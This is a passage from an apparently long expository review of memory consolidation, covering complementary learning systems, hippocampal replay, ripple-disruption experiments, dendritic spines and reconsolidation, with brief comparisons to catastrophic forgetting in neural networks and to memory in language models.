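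Two days after the rats were first given the new flavours, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of them. After recovering, these rats still remembered both the old and new pairs, so their memory of the new pairs no longer depended on the hippocampus. However, they could not learn any more pairs. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats showed no improvement after one exposure to two new pairs. The rapid learning therefore required both a working hippocampus and familiarity with the arena.

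In a second experiment, in 2011, the same group looked for signs of change in the neocortex itself. Rats that met two new pairs in the familiar arena showed much more activity of genes linked to synaptic change than rats that met six new pairs in an unfamiliar one, even though they had less to learn.

McClelland replied that the penguin had been a special case. It partly contradicts what the network had already learned, because it is classed with the birds but swims like a fish. He repeated the simulation with a trout, which swims like other fish, and a cardinal, which flies like other birds. With focused training and the same settings as for the penguin, the network learned about either animal quickly and with little interference. The penguin took many more presentations and interfered much more with earlier learning.

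In another simulation, McClelland invented items that mixed the features of plants and animals, such as "xyzzx", which was both a plant and a fish and could sing. Before training, the network's output for "fish" was about 0.25 for both the trout and xyzzx, so the initial error on that output was the same. The network still learned about the trout far faster, probably because the trout only needs a link to the pattern that salmon and sunfish already share, and all its errors change the network towards that link. The errors for xyzzx change the network towards both plants and fish, and these changes partly cancel.

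In the revised theory, the neocortex can safely learn fast when new material is consistent with what it has already learned. This fits the finding that pretraining protected Hetherington's networks when old and new items were alike. The revision also makes the theory harder to refute, because any case of rapid learning can count as consistent with prior knowledge unless researchers specify beforehand what would be inconsistent. McClelland describes the simulations as small steps, and they concern facts about animals rather than places in an arena. Tse and colleagues' rats still needed a hippocampus at first, so their experiments change the theory's timing but not its claim that the brain has two learning systems.

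### Which memories to replay and which to consolidate

Interleaving each new experience with every old memory would be impractical for a brain, because an adult knows far more than the 32 facts that the network in the penguin simulation had to revisit. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a new experience might reactivate related memories, and that the brain might interleave only these.

The simulation gives some reason to expect that revisiting only related memories would work, since learning about the penguin mostly damaged what the network knew about other birds. Interference comes from overlap, so someone learning about penguins would need to revisit robins and canaries but not the multiplication table. However, it is hard to know which memories are related, because the overlap that matters is between activity patterns and may not match what a person would call similar. For example, Peng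 and colleagues found that training on pictures can damage a network's ability to judge the mood of a sentence.

Kumaran and colleagues leave open which memories are chosen. In another version of their proposal, the neocortex generates patterns from its own knowledge and mixes them with new memories from the hippocampus. The brain could then protect what it had learned from old experiences without keeping a record of each one.

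They also suggest that the brain reactivates important events more often than their frequency alone would predict. Suppose a child has met 99 friendly dogs and one that attacked. In a plain average, the attack counts for 1 percent. If the hippocampus replays the attack 24 more times, it makes up 25 of 124 experiences, or about a fifth. Learning in the neocortex would then make the child careful around dogs, even though most dogs are harmless.

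In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue for a different criterion, that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as this improves its predictions about new situations. In their model, a "student" network (the neocortex) learns to predict a "teacher" (the environment). A "notebook" (the hippocampus) stores examples from the teacher and replays them to the student.

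When the teacher's answers contained no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions in new cases. With some noise, the predictions improved for a while and then got worse, because the student began to overfit, or learn the noise in its examples. When the answers were mostly noise, any replay made the predictions worse. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating a memory when more consolidation would make its predictions worse, and leaves the rest of the memory in the hippocampus.

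Their example is a girl's day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds can swim and that fresh strawberries taste sweet. The fact that her father's shirt matched the strawberries doesn't help her predict anything, so remembering it should depend on her hippocampus for as long as the memory lasts. The neocortex should also learn arbitrary facts if they are useful for prediction. Nothing about the name Paris makes it the capital of France, but someone who learns that it is can answer the question correctly next time.

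The two proposals make different predictions about the dog attack. Kumaran and colleagues would expect extra replay because the event was surprising and frightening. On Sun and colleagues' theory, surprise and fright are not enough reason to consolidate it, and the neocortex should learn only what reliably predicts an attack, such as a growl. An experiment that varied fright and predictability separately could help decide between the two.

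Sun and colleagues' theory might also explain why some laboratories find graded amnesia and others don't. In their model, damage to the notebook causes graded amnesia for predictable experiences and equal loss of memories of all ages for unpredictable ones. But they admit that nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable an actual experiment is, so the match with past results rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The theory also doesn't specify how the brain would estimate predictability or stop consolidation at the right moment.

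### Rival accounts

Multiple trace theory contradicts the idea that detailed memories ever leave the hippocampus. According to *The mysteries of remote memory*, the theory holds that the brain encodes a memory of an event again each time someone retrieves it, adding another trace. When the person remembers the event, either the detailed version in the hippocampus or the general one in the neocortex may dominate, depending on the circumstances.

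Extra traces can produce graded amnesia without any transfer. Suppose an injury destroys 70 percent of hippocampal traces at random. A recent memory with one trace has a 30 percent chance of surviving, while an old memory retrieved often enough to have five traces has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Total destruction of the hippocampus should remove the details of both, so the best test is whether patients with complete damage can still relive remote events in detail. Whatever the answer, multiple trace theory leaves the case for two systems intact. It drops the standard theory's complete transfer but keeps the division between a hippocampus that quickly records particulars and a neocortex that gradually extracts the gist.

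In *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) dispute that case. They argue that the conflicts behind the theory, between storing episodes and learning rules and between learning and remembering, come from networks that were too small. They trained networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the hidden units needed to memorize the data. Each network learned one set of answers and then a different set for the same inputs, much as in the AB-AC experiments. The networks with spare capacity learned both the rule and the exceptions better than the small ones, and kept more of both after the second round of training.

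The result fits other findings on network size, but it leaves out much of what the two-system theory explains. Each dataset had only ten examples of five numbers, and training continued until the loss had almost stopped falling over 5,000 passes. A system that needs thousands of passes can't learn about the lion from one encounter. A single system also doesn't obviously explain why damage to the hippocampus severely impairs new learning of events but spares skills and old knowledge.

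*Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) describes a model of the neocortex alone that can store individual examples in dense, overlapping patterns. The model could hold only a limited number of examples and generalized poorly from them, which supports the case for a separate system with sparse patterns.

*Why the Brain Consolidates* (Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives spare capacity the opposite role. It argues that large networks need consolidation more than small ones do, because large networks have room to memorize useless detail. In this account, consolidation serves "predictive forgetting", the removal of information that doesn't help predict what comes next. Someone learning to tell cats from dogs at first takes in the lighting and furniture as well as the animals' ears, and the brain can later discard the lighting and furniture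 offline.

The mathematics concerns the generalization gap Δ, which is how much worse a learner does on new cases than on those it trained on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap has an upper limit proportional to

√((I(X; Z | Y) + C) / n)

Here X is the original experience, Z is the stored memory and Y is the outcome to predict. I(X; Z | Y) measures how much information the memory gives about the experience once the outcome is known. For a memory of a cat, that would include details of the furniture around it. C measures how much information the encoder's settings give about the training data, and n is the number of examples. Cutting I(X; Z | Y) + C to a quarter of its value halves the limit on the gap. The actual gap may be well below the limit, so lowering the limit doesn't guarantee better generalization.

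In one simulation, Fountas and colleagues varied the size of a network's internal code for small photographs. Below 64 units, replay made little difference because the code had no room for irrelevant detail. With 256 units or more, the network overfitted severely when trained on the original codes. When trained on codes it had regenerated and compressed offline, it overfitted much less and was more accurate on new pictures.

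Extra capacity helped in Hewson and colleagues' experiment but led to overfitting in this one, although both tested how networks handle new cases. The results are hard to compare directly because Hewson and colleagues measured accuracy, while the overfitting in the other experiment is a gap between old and new cases, which can widen even if accuracy on new cases doesn't fall. The tasks were also very different, with ten short lists of numbers in one and photographs in the other. Neither experiment settles whether a network as large as the neocortex needs offline compression to generalize well. If it does, predictive forgetting is a separate reason for consolidation and would apply even if the brain were never at risk of overwriting anything.

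### Weights and context in language models

Language models also combine a slow store with a fast one. The weights hold general knowledge built up from a huge number of examples, while anything in the context window can influence the next answer immediately. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares the weights to the slow system and learning from context to rapid learning in the hippocampus. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, instead compares the context window to working memory, searchable notes from earlier sessions to memory for events, and fine-tuning to the learning of facts and skills.

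Herd's version fits the clinical evidence better. H.M. could reason about what was in front of him and draw on old knowledge, but he formed almost no lasting memories. A model without notes is in much the same position. Notes give it a record of particular events that it can search by content, which is closer to what H.M. had lost.

Some behavioural evidence supports the broader parallel. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes work in which people sorted pictures less accurately after interleaved training than after practising one task at a time, while an ordinary network did better with interleaving. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats interleaving as always best. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers an explanation. People tend to benefit from practising one task at a time when a short rule governs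 it, and from interleaving when no such rule exists. A network that can learn both from context and by changing its weights shows a similar division. Interleaving helps the learning in its weights, which is the only kind that suffers from catastrophic forgetting.

Language models lack routine transfer from the fast store to the slow one. In the theory, an event that the hippocampus recorded today can start to change the neocortex tonight, without anyone deciding that it should. In a language model, even saved notes remain text that the model has to read again. Developers can fine-tune a model on old conversations, but they choose what to train on and when.

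Researchers are trying to supply the missing step. *EVAF* (2026) describes a system that selects some of what a language model has processed and consolidates it into additional weights. The paper treats the two stores as an engineering pattern and explicitly avoids equating them with the hippocampus and the cortex. Fountas and colleagues also tested their theory on a language model, Llama-3-8B, as it solved school mathematics problems. A small added network repeatedly rewrote the model's stored record of its context, which reduced overfitting. The language model's own weights stayed frozen, so the experiment improved the fast store without transferring anything to the slow one.

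The missing transfer also protects a model, because a conversation about penguins cannot damage what the weights encode about robins. Fine-tuning removes that protection and, unless developers mix in old material, is the same procedure as the focused training in the penguin simulation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because training on the penguin damaged the network's knowledge by partly contradicting it, whereas training on school mathematics in Alssum and colleagues' experiment weakened refusals without contradicting them.

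## What does replay do in the brain?

Complementary learning systems theory requires the brain to mix new memories with old ones, and hippocampal replay is the leading candidate for how it does this. For replay to protect old learning as the theory describes, it has to include old memories, and those memories have to depend on it. There is strong evidence that replay occurs and fairly good evidence that new memories benefit from it, but much weaker evidence that old memories need it.

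### How researchers record replay

Most of the evidence comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, so a researcher who records enough of them can tell where the rat is from their firing alone. When the rat pauses or falls into non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of very fast electrical oscillation that last about a tenth of a second. Place cells become much more active during ripples, even though the rat is staying in one place.

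*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes a classic experiment from 1994. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats foraged on a circular platform and while they slept before and afterwards. Cells that had fired together on the platform also fired together in the sleep that followed, especially during ripples. They had not done so in the sleep beforehand, which suggests that the pattern came from the experience. Later experiments found that the cells also fire in the same order as they did while the rat was running, and that they replay whole routes in 100 to 300 milliseconds, about 20 times faster than the rat ran them.

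Suppose five place cells fire in the order A, B, C, D, E as a rat runs down a track in four seconds. In a replay of that run, the same cells would fire in the same order within about 0.2 seconds. Five cells can fire in 120 orders, so if every order were equally likely, the right one would turn up by chance about ten times in 1,200 ripples. To rule out chance matches, researchers shuffle the data at least 100 times, assigning each cell's activity to another cell's place on the track. They count an event as replay only if it traces a route better than nearly all the shuffled versions. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that this test can be too lenient, because real neurons don't fire independently of one another. Some laboratories also report "preplay" of tracks the rat has not yet visited. Preplay may be a statistical error or a sign of ready-made sequences in the hippocampus, but it seems to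 be a weaker effect than replay.

If the hippocampus trains the neocortex, replay should appear in the neocortex too. Rats replay routes in the visual cortex, usually at the same time as similar routes in the hippocampus. In the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which receive much of the hippocampus's output, replay occurs about 10 milliseconds after replay in the hippocampus. However, some replay in the visual cortex seemed to occur without matching replay in the hippocampus. Either the recordings missed the relevant hippocampal cells or the neocortex can start a replay itself.

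### Interrupting ripples

To test whether memory depends on replay, researchers have to prevent replay and see what the animal fails to remember. They usually do this by interrupting ripples. A computer detects the start of each ripple and triggers a brief electrical pulse that cuts it short.

In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) trained rats to find food in a maze with eight arms and used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples while the rats slept after training. Control rats also received pulses during sleep, but outside ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples learned more slowly and performed consistently worse than the controls, so the electrical stimulation alone can't explain the difference.

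In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010) trained rats on two identical tasks every day. An hour of rest followed each task, and the researchers interrupted ripples in only one of the two rest periods. The rats learned faster on the task that was followed by rest with uninterrupted ripples. Because the study compared each rat with itself, differences in ability between animals could not have produced this result.

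Tse and colleagues found that rats with relevant prior knowledge learn rapidly. In the more recent *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), four rats first mastered six associations, after which rats normally learn new ones quickly. Interrupting ripples during rest and sleep after the new learning interfered with this advantage.

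The pulses might also damage memories that the hippocampus has already stored, as Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out. Damage is unlikely to explain an improvement in memory, so experiments that produce one are valuable. In one experiment, rats had too little time to learn the positions of two objects. They remembered the positions anyway if researchers stimulated the prefrontal cortex whenever a ripple occurred during sleep. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024) cites another study in which longer ripples improved memory and shorter ones impaired it.

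Ripples and replay don't always occur together. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, recorded replay without ripples in awake rats, so interrupting ripples may leave some replay intact. When Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, kept rats awake after they had explored a new maze, ripples continued at least as often as in normal sleep, but replay declined. *Deficit in hippocampal ripples does not preclude spatial memory formation* (2019) reports that a strain of mice with poorly formed ripples could still learn locations. Together, the experiments make it likely that activity during ripples helps animals learn, but they don't prove that the replayed sequences are responsible or that all spatial memory requires them.

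Most of these experiments also tested something the animals had just learned or were still learning. Older memories matter more for the comparison with catastrophic forgetting in networks.

### Which experiences the brain replays

Yang, Sun and colleagues investigated why some experiences are replayed more than others in *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples* (2023 preprint; the work was published in *Science* in 2024). Mice ran through a figure-eight maze, alternating left and right turns for water. The firing of their hippocampal neurons drifted steadily over the session, so the researchers could use it to tell roughly which lap a mouse was on as well as where it was. When a mouse stopped to drink, ripples occurred after some laps but not others, and they most often replayed the current lap.

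The laps that the mice replayed most during these pauses were also the ones they replayed most in later sleep, with a correlation of 0.86. Yang and colleagues propose that ripples during waking tag an experience for consolidation. NYU Langone Health went further when it announced the *Science* paper, saying that events followed by few or no ripples failed to form lasting memories. The preprint measured which laps the mice replayed, but not which ones they remembered. Something else, such as alertness on a particular lap, may have increased both kinds of replay.

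In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) compared tracks that differed in how many laps rats ran on them or how familiar the rats were with them. Sleep replay of a track increased in proportion to the number of laps but decreased with familiarity. As in the mice, replay during waking predicted which track the rats would replay more in sleep.

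The decrease with familiarity doesn't fit well with the idea that replay protects old learning, since the best-known track was replayed least. Familiar memories may need less protection, but a preference for replaying recent experience would also leave old, rarely used memories unprotected. Howard, Skorheim and Pilly (2022), in *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, simulated a brain in which memories compete for limited replay, and those used recently or often have the best chance. In that model, a memory in the hippocampus fades over about ten days without replay, but replay can keep refreshing it as long as no other experience competes with it. With competition, replay would mostly go to memories already used in daily life, even though unused memories are most at risk.

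Replay does not always favour recent experience. In another experiment that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues review, rats ran laps on one part of a maze but preferentially replayed the parts they had not visited recently. This seems to protect old knowledge, but the rats were awake, and replay may have a different purpose in awake animals than in sleeping ones.

### Replay and planning

One purpose of replay is planning. Rats about to set off along a track mostly replay routes forwards, whereas rats that have just reached a reward mostly replay them backwards. In an open arena, replays tended to point in the direction the rats were about to go when they were heading for a hidden goal, but not when they were foraging at random. Some replays join parts of a maze that the rat had experienced only separately. These replays don't record a route the rat had taken, but they would be useful for finding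 a new one.

There is also some causal evidence. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (*Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, 2012) interrupted ripples in awake rats on a W-shaped track, where the rats had to remember their last choice to make the next one correctly. Rats with interrupted ripples learned more slowly and made more mistakes than controls, although the groups were small (six, four and four animals). Deceuninck and Kloosterman (*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, 2024) found no such effect in tasks that repeatedly required rats to learn new locations. Awake ripples may therefore matter for some decisions without being necessary for remembering places.

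Replay does not always match the animal's next move. Rats that had received shocks at one end of a track replayed the path towards that end, then turned and ran the other way. They may have been recalling the danger to avoid it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that replay serves decisions while an animal is busy with a task and consolidation when it is idle or asleep. If so, an awake rat may replay an old route because it needs the information, and sleep is a better time to look for replay that protects old memories.

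### Old and new memories in sleep

A 2025 experiment at Cornell University found that sleeping mice replay newer and older memories at different times. Chang and Tang (2025), who ran the experiment with several colleagues, summarize it in *Window to the soul*. Mice sleep with their eyes open, so the researchers could watch their pupils shrink and widen about once a minute during non-REM sleep. Patterns of brain activity linked to new memories returned more often when the pupils were small, and patterns linked to older memories returned more often when the pupils were large.

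The mice spent several days learning where to find sugar in a board full of holes, and then learned a new location. During the sleep that followed, the researchers interrupted ripples only while the mice's pupils were small. The mice forgot the new location but still remembered the familiar one. Mice that had learned a single location showed no memory loss when the researchers interrupted only the ripples that occurred while their pupils were large.

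NIMH's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones* suggests that this separation prevents old and new memories from mixing. The alternation also resembles the interleaved learning that complementary learning systems theory requires. But the experiment showed only that the new memory needed replay. To show that old memories need it too, researchers would have to interrupt the large-pupil ripples and find that memory of the familiar location faded. Neither Chang and Tang nor NIMH reports such a finding.

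Monkeys may replay old memories more strongly than new ones. In *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques*, Abbaspoor, Aljishi and Hoffman (2026) trained two macaques to choose the right item on each of four touch screens in turn. On a typical first day, a monkey worked on a new sequence in one corner of its enclosure and an old one in the opposite corner. It had learned the old sequence an average of about six weeks earlier and had not seen it since. That night, groups of neurons that favoured the old sequence reactivated more strongly than those that favoured the new one.

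This is rare evidence of replay for a memory that is weeks old, and it differs from the finding in rats that replay declines with familiarity. However, the monkeys had practised the old sequence again that day. Both old and new sequences also reactivated more strongly if they were the last thing the monkey did before sleep. The experiment therefore can't show whether a brain replays an old memory that hasn't been recalled recently, which is when protection would matter most.

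Old memories may not need continual replay if early consolidation makes them robust. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, An, Yang and Wang (2026) let mice explore somewhere new after they learned the location of an object. Exploring made the mice forget the location only if it happened within a limited period after learning. On this view, replay would protect a memory mainly by strengthening it while it is new, which fits the disruption experiments well. But exploring a new place conflicts with the earlier learning much less than a second set of answers to the same questions would, and An and colleagues did not test whether replay made the memory robust.

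### A network that sleeps between tasks

Simulations can show whether replay would, in principle, be enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, Golden, Delanois and colleagues (2022) built a network whose units communicate in brief pulses, as real neurons do. The network controlled a simulated animal that searched for food. In Task 1, horizontal pairs of particles brought a reward and pairs along one diagonal brought a punishment. In Task 2, vertical pairs brought the reward and pairs along the other diagonal brought the punishment. The animal's score was the proportion of the pairs it collected that brought a reward, so an animal moving at random would score about 0.5.

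| Training after Task 1 | Score on Task 1 | Score on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Task 2 alone | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Task 2 alternating with Task 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Task 2 alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Training the network on Task 2 alone erased what it had learned on Task 1. Short periods of simulated sleep prevented this about as well as interleaved learning did, even though the network received no further training on Task 1.

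To simulate sleep, the researchers switched off the network's input and stimulated its middle layer with random pulses. The learning rule strengthened a connection when the sending unit fired just before the receiving unit. Strong connections are the most likely to produce that sequence, so sleep strengthened them further. This restored the connections for Task 1, but only if sleep came before training on Task 2 had weakened them too much. The random stimulation did not teach the network tasks it had never learned.

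The two-weight unit from earlier helps explain the result. The weights that solve task A lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and those that solve task B lie on the line w₁ = 0. The lines cross at (0, 1), but training on B alone leads to a different point on B's line. Golden and colleagues found that sleep kept their network's weights close to the solutions for the old task, while training on the new task moved them towards the point where the two sets of solutions meet.

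The model shows that a network can protect an old task without storing any examples of it, which removes one objection to replay as an explanation, but it can't show that brains work this way. Golden and colleagues call it extremely simplified. It has no hippocampus, and it imitates REM sleep, whereas most recordings of hippocampal replay come from non-REM sleep. The researchers also decided when the network slept and matched each middle unit's firing rate in sleep to its average during training. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* (2025) describes an earlier model in which REM sleep also replays well-learned patterns, while non-REM sleep replays recent experience. A strong test in animals would be to block the reactivation of an old memory while the animal learns something that conflicts with it, and see whether the old memory disappears as Task 1 did.

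### Replay in people

Human evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers can seldom record individual neurons in people. *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition* describes an experiment in which people studied an array of images in a room with a particular smell. They remembered more if the researchers released the same smell during their deep sleep. The smell presumably set off replay, but nobody observed it. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) inferred replay from magnetic fields around the heads of 25 people learning a sequence of movements. Replay tended to occur when their pupils were small, much as replay of new memories did in the mice, although the people were awake.

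Implanted electrodes provide more direct evidence. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* (2018) reports that activity patterns for particular items returned during hippocampal ripples in non-REM sleep. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* (2020) reports that learned firing sequences returned in the motor cortex while people rested, apparently both when awake and in light sleep. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026), stronger and more precise replay in the human hippocampus predicts better memory the next day. These findings are correlations and concern material that people had just learned.

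Reactivation alone may not protect a human memory. In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does* (2025), researchers reactivated a memory in people who were awake, and those people did worse after interfering material. In an earlier study by the same researchers, interference after a nap caused no such drop. Recalling a memory may make it temporarily easier to disturb, in which case sleep must add something that makes reactivation safe.

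Nobody appears to have observed replay of anything like a value, such as honesty. Researchers identify replay by matching activity during rest to a pattern they recorded earlier, and those patterns have come from routes, images and movements. Caring about honesty has no single location or order of events, so to look for its replay, a researcher would first need to find activity that accompanies it across many different situations. Neuroscientists also use "value" in a different sense, to mean the reward an animal expects from a place or an action, and animals do tend to replay rewarded experiences more.

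The closest result may be an experiment in which researchers stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping animals each time a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the animals spent more time in the spot where that cell fires. Brain activity during sleep can therefore change what an animal seeks, at least when an experimenter supplies the reward, though a preference for one spot is much narrower than a value such as honesty.

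## How do synapses protect old learning, and can networks copy them?

Replay would protect a memory by repeating it, while synaptic consolidation would do so by making the synapses that hold it harder to change. Engineers can imitate synaptic consolidation with a rule that limits how far each weight in a network can move. The best-known rule of this kind was inspired by experiments on mice.

### How a strengthened synapse becomes stable

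If researchers send a rapid burst of signals into a synapse, it responds more strongly afterwards. This effect, long-term potentiation, is the standard laboratory model of how learning changes a synapse. *Synapses tagged, memories kept*, a review from 2024, distinguishes an early form, which fades within minutes to hours, from a late form, which can last for days or even months. The late form requires the neuron to make new proteins. According to *Different Rho GTPase dependent signaling pathways*, the strengthening also stabilizes in a faster stage, over the first 10 to 30 minutes, probably because the synapse rebuilds its internal skeleton. Before it stabilizes, several treatments can easily undo it.

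The neuron makes many of the new proteins in its cell body, which may be hundreds of micrometres from the synapse that needs them. According to the leading hypothesis, synaptic tagging and capture, stimulation leaves a temporary molecular tag on a synapse, and tagged synapses capture the proteins when they arrive. *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP* (2026) explains that the neuron can make the proteins before or after the tag appears. A weakly stimulated synapse could therefore become stable because a stronger event made the same neuron produce proteins at about the same time. If so, whether a change lasts depends partly on what else happened that day, not only on how useful it is.

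### Spines that outlast the lesson

Most excitatory synapses in the neocortex are on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. Larger spines usually have stronger synapses, so researchers can follow some effects of learning by watching spines through a microscope.

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, measured spine growth in mice learning to stay on an accelerating rotating rod. Over two days of training, the mice grew new spines amounting to roughly 5 to 7 percent of the total in the motor cortex. Running a similar distance on a slow rod did not increase spine growth, so exercise alone wasn't the cause. After the two days, more of the same training didn't increase spine growth, but learning to run backwards did.

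More than 75 percent of the new spines were gone two weeks later, although more survived if the mice kept training. A week after training began, the mice that had kept the most new spines from the first two days ran best (a correlation of 0.93). The total number of new spines had almost no relation to performance. The best runners had also lost more of their older spines, so learning seems to involve removing connections as well as adding them.

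In the motor cortex, 2 of 42 new spines were still present after at least three months, and in a region that handles whisker sensations, 2 of 50 were still present after at least five. The researchers fitted curves to the spine counts and estimated that about 0.8 percent of each day's new spines have an average lifetime of 73 to 80 months. A mouse lives for about 36 months, so a spine with an average lifetime of 80 months would have a 64 percent chance (e^(−36/80)) of outliving the animal. The estimate implies that about two million of the spines formed in two days of learning would survive to the end of the mouse's life, although it is a long extrapolation from a small number of spines.

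At four months old, mice that had trained for a week at one month still ran better than untrained mice, although they had lost about 30 percent of their early spines by then. A skill spread over many synapses can apparently survive the loss of some of them.

Spines in the hippocampus are less durable. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* reports that in mice these spines last for weeks, about as long as the animals' memories of events. We would expect this difference from complementary learning systems theory.

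### Separate synapses for separate skills

Surviving spines correlate with performance. To test whether those spines held the skill, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues shrank them in a 2015 experiment, using a protein they had designed to accumulate in recently strengthened spines and shrink them under blue light. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) reports that mice that had learned to stay on the rotating rod performed worse after receiving the light, and that the mice that had improved most lost most. Mice kept the skill if they lacked the protein, or if the light shrank spines that a different task had strengthened in the same part of the cortex.

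More than half of the spines that changed during training on a second task, walking along a beam, had not changed during rod training. Retraining on the rod, by contrast, strengthened many of the spines that the first rod training had strengthened. The neurons involved in the two tasks overlapped more than the synapses did. If a neuron can take part in two tasks while changing different synapses for each, the kind of overlap that French blamed for interference does not have to cause forgetting.

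In another 2015 experiment, Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan found a way neurons might keep the synapses for different tasks apart. Mice ran forwards and backwards on a treadmill, and the two tasks triggered bursts of calcium in different branches of the same neurons. Each burst strengthened the spines active on that branch at the time. When the researchers silenced a class of inhibitory neurons, both tasks often triggered bursts in the same branches. Learning one task then weakened spines that the other had strengthened, and the mice lost some of their improvement on the earlier task. This is some of the most direct evidence that a brain avoids overwriting by keeping the changes from different tasks apart.

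Researchers disagree about how often branches act separately. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, recorded much longer stretches of dendrite than Cichon and Gan had, which makes it easier to tell whether a burst is confined to one branch. Most bursts occurred throughout the cell. At one detection threshold, about 15 percent of the activity in the upper branches of deep-layer neurons was independent of the rest of the cell, compared with about 4 percent in neurons nearer the surface. However, signals related to the task still differed between branches. The study recorded from a different part of the cortex while mice decided which way to lick, so it doesn't directly contradict the treadmill result, but it suggests that the separation is a matter of degree.

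Stronger synapses may not be the only way the brain stores a memory. Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice learned to fear a place and were then immediately given a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The mice later showed no sign of the fear, but it returned when researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning. Some of the memory must have survived without the usual strengthening, perhaps in the pattern of connections. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) lists a demanding test that would help settle the question: creating a memory in an untrained animal by artificially making the right synaptic changes. The review found very little evidence that anyone could do this.

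### Recall can make a memory changeable again

In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported evidence that recalling a consolidated memory can make it unstable again. They taught rats to fear a tone, played the tone again on a later day, and then injected the amygdala, a structure important for fear, with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The rats later showed much less fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone just before the injection.

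Researchers call the process reconsolidation. On this account, recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and the brain has to stabilize it again. *Enhancing Psychological Interventions for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Treatment* describes similar findings in the rodent hippocampus, where blocking protein synthesis immediately after recall can disrupt a memory, but blocking it long afterwards has no effect.

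Reconsolidation has proved hard to produce reliably. *Over the Edge*, a study of treatment for fear of spiders, notes that older and stronger memories resist it more. According to *Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice*, a reminder may not trigger it unless something about the reminder surprises the animal, such as the absence of an expected shock. That paper reports several failed attempts to weaken fear in mice with propranolol, a blood pressure drug. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) could not replicate their own laboratory's earlier success with the drug in people, though they caution that their result is not straightforward to interpret.

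The conditions are plausible, since a memory that has just led to a wrong prediction is more likely to need revision. They also make the theory hard to test. When a drug fails to disrupt a memory, the theory's defenders can say that the reminder never made the memory unstable, and there is no agreed way to check. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that consolidation always makes a memory permanently stable, but it doesn't show that every recall makes a memory unstable.

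### Synapses with hidden states

Neuroscientists don't fully know what determines how long a synapse lasts. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026) describes the factors behind a spine's lifetime as only partly understood. Theorists have instead asked what properties a synapse would need to learn quickly and still retain memories for a long time.

Suppose a synapse can only be weak or strong, and each new memory sets it to the required strength with probability q. Later memories do the same, so they gradually overwrite the earlier one. If the memories are random and there are N synapses, the strength of a memory's trace compared with the background noise, after t further memories, is about

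q√N (1 − q)ᵗ

The memory is lost roughly when this ratio falls below 1. With a million synapses and q = 0.5, the ratio starts at 500 but falls below 1 after nine more memories. With a hundred times as many synapses, the memory would still last for only about twelve more. With a million synapses and q = 0.01, it lasts for about 230 more memories, but its ratio starts at only 10. The choice of q therefore involves the stability-plasticity dilemma, because lowering q makes every memory last longer but start weaker.

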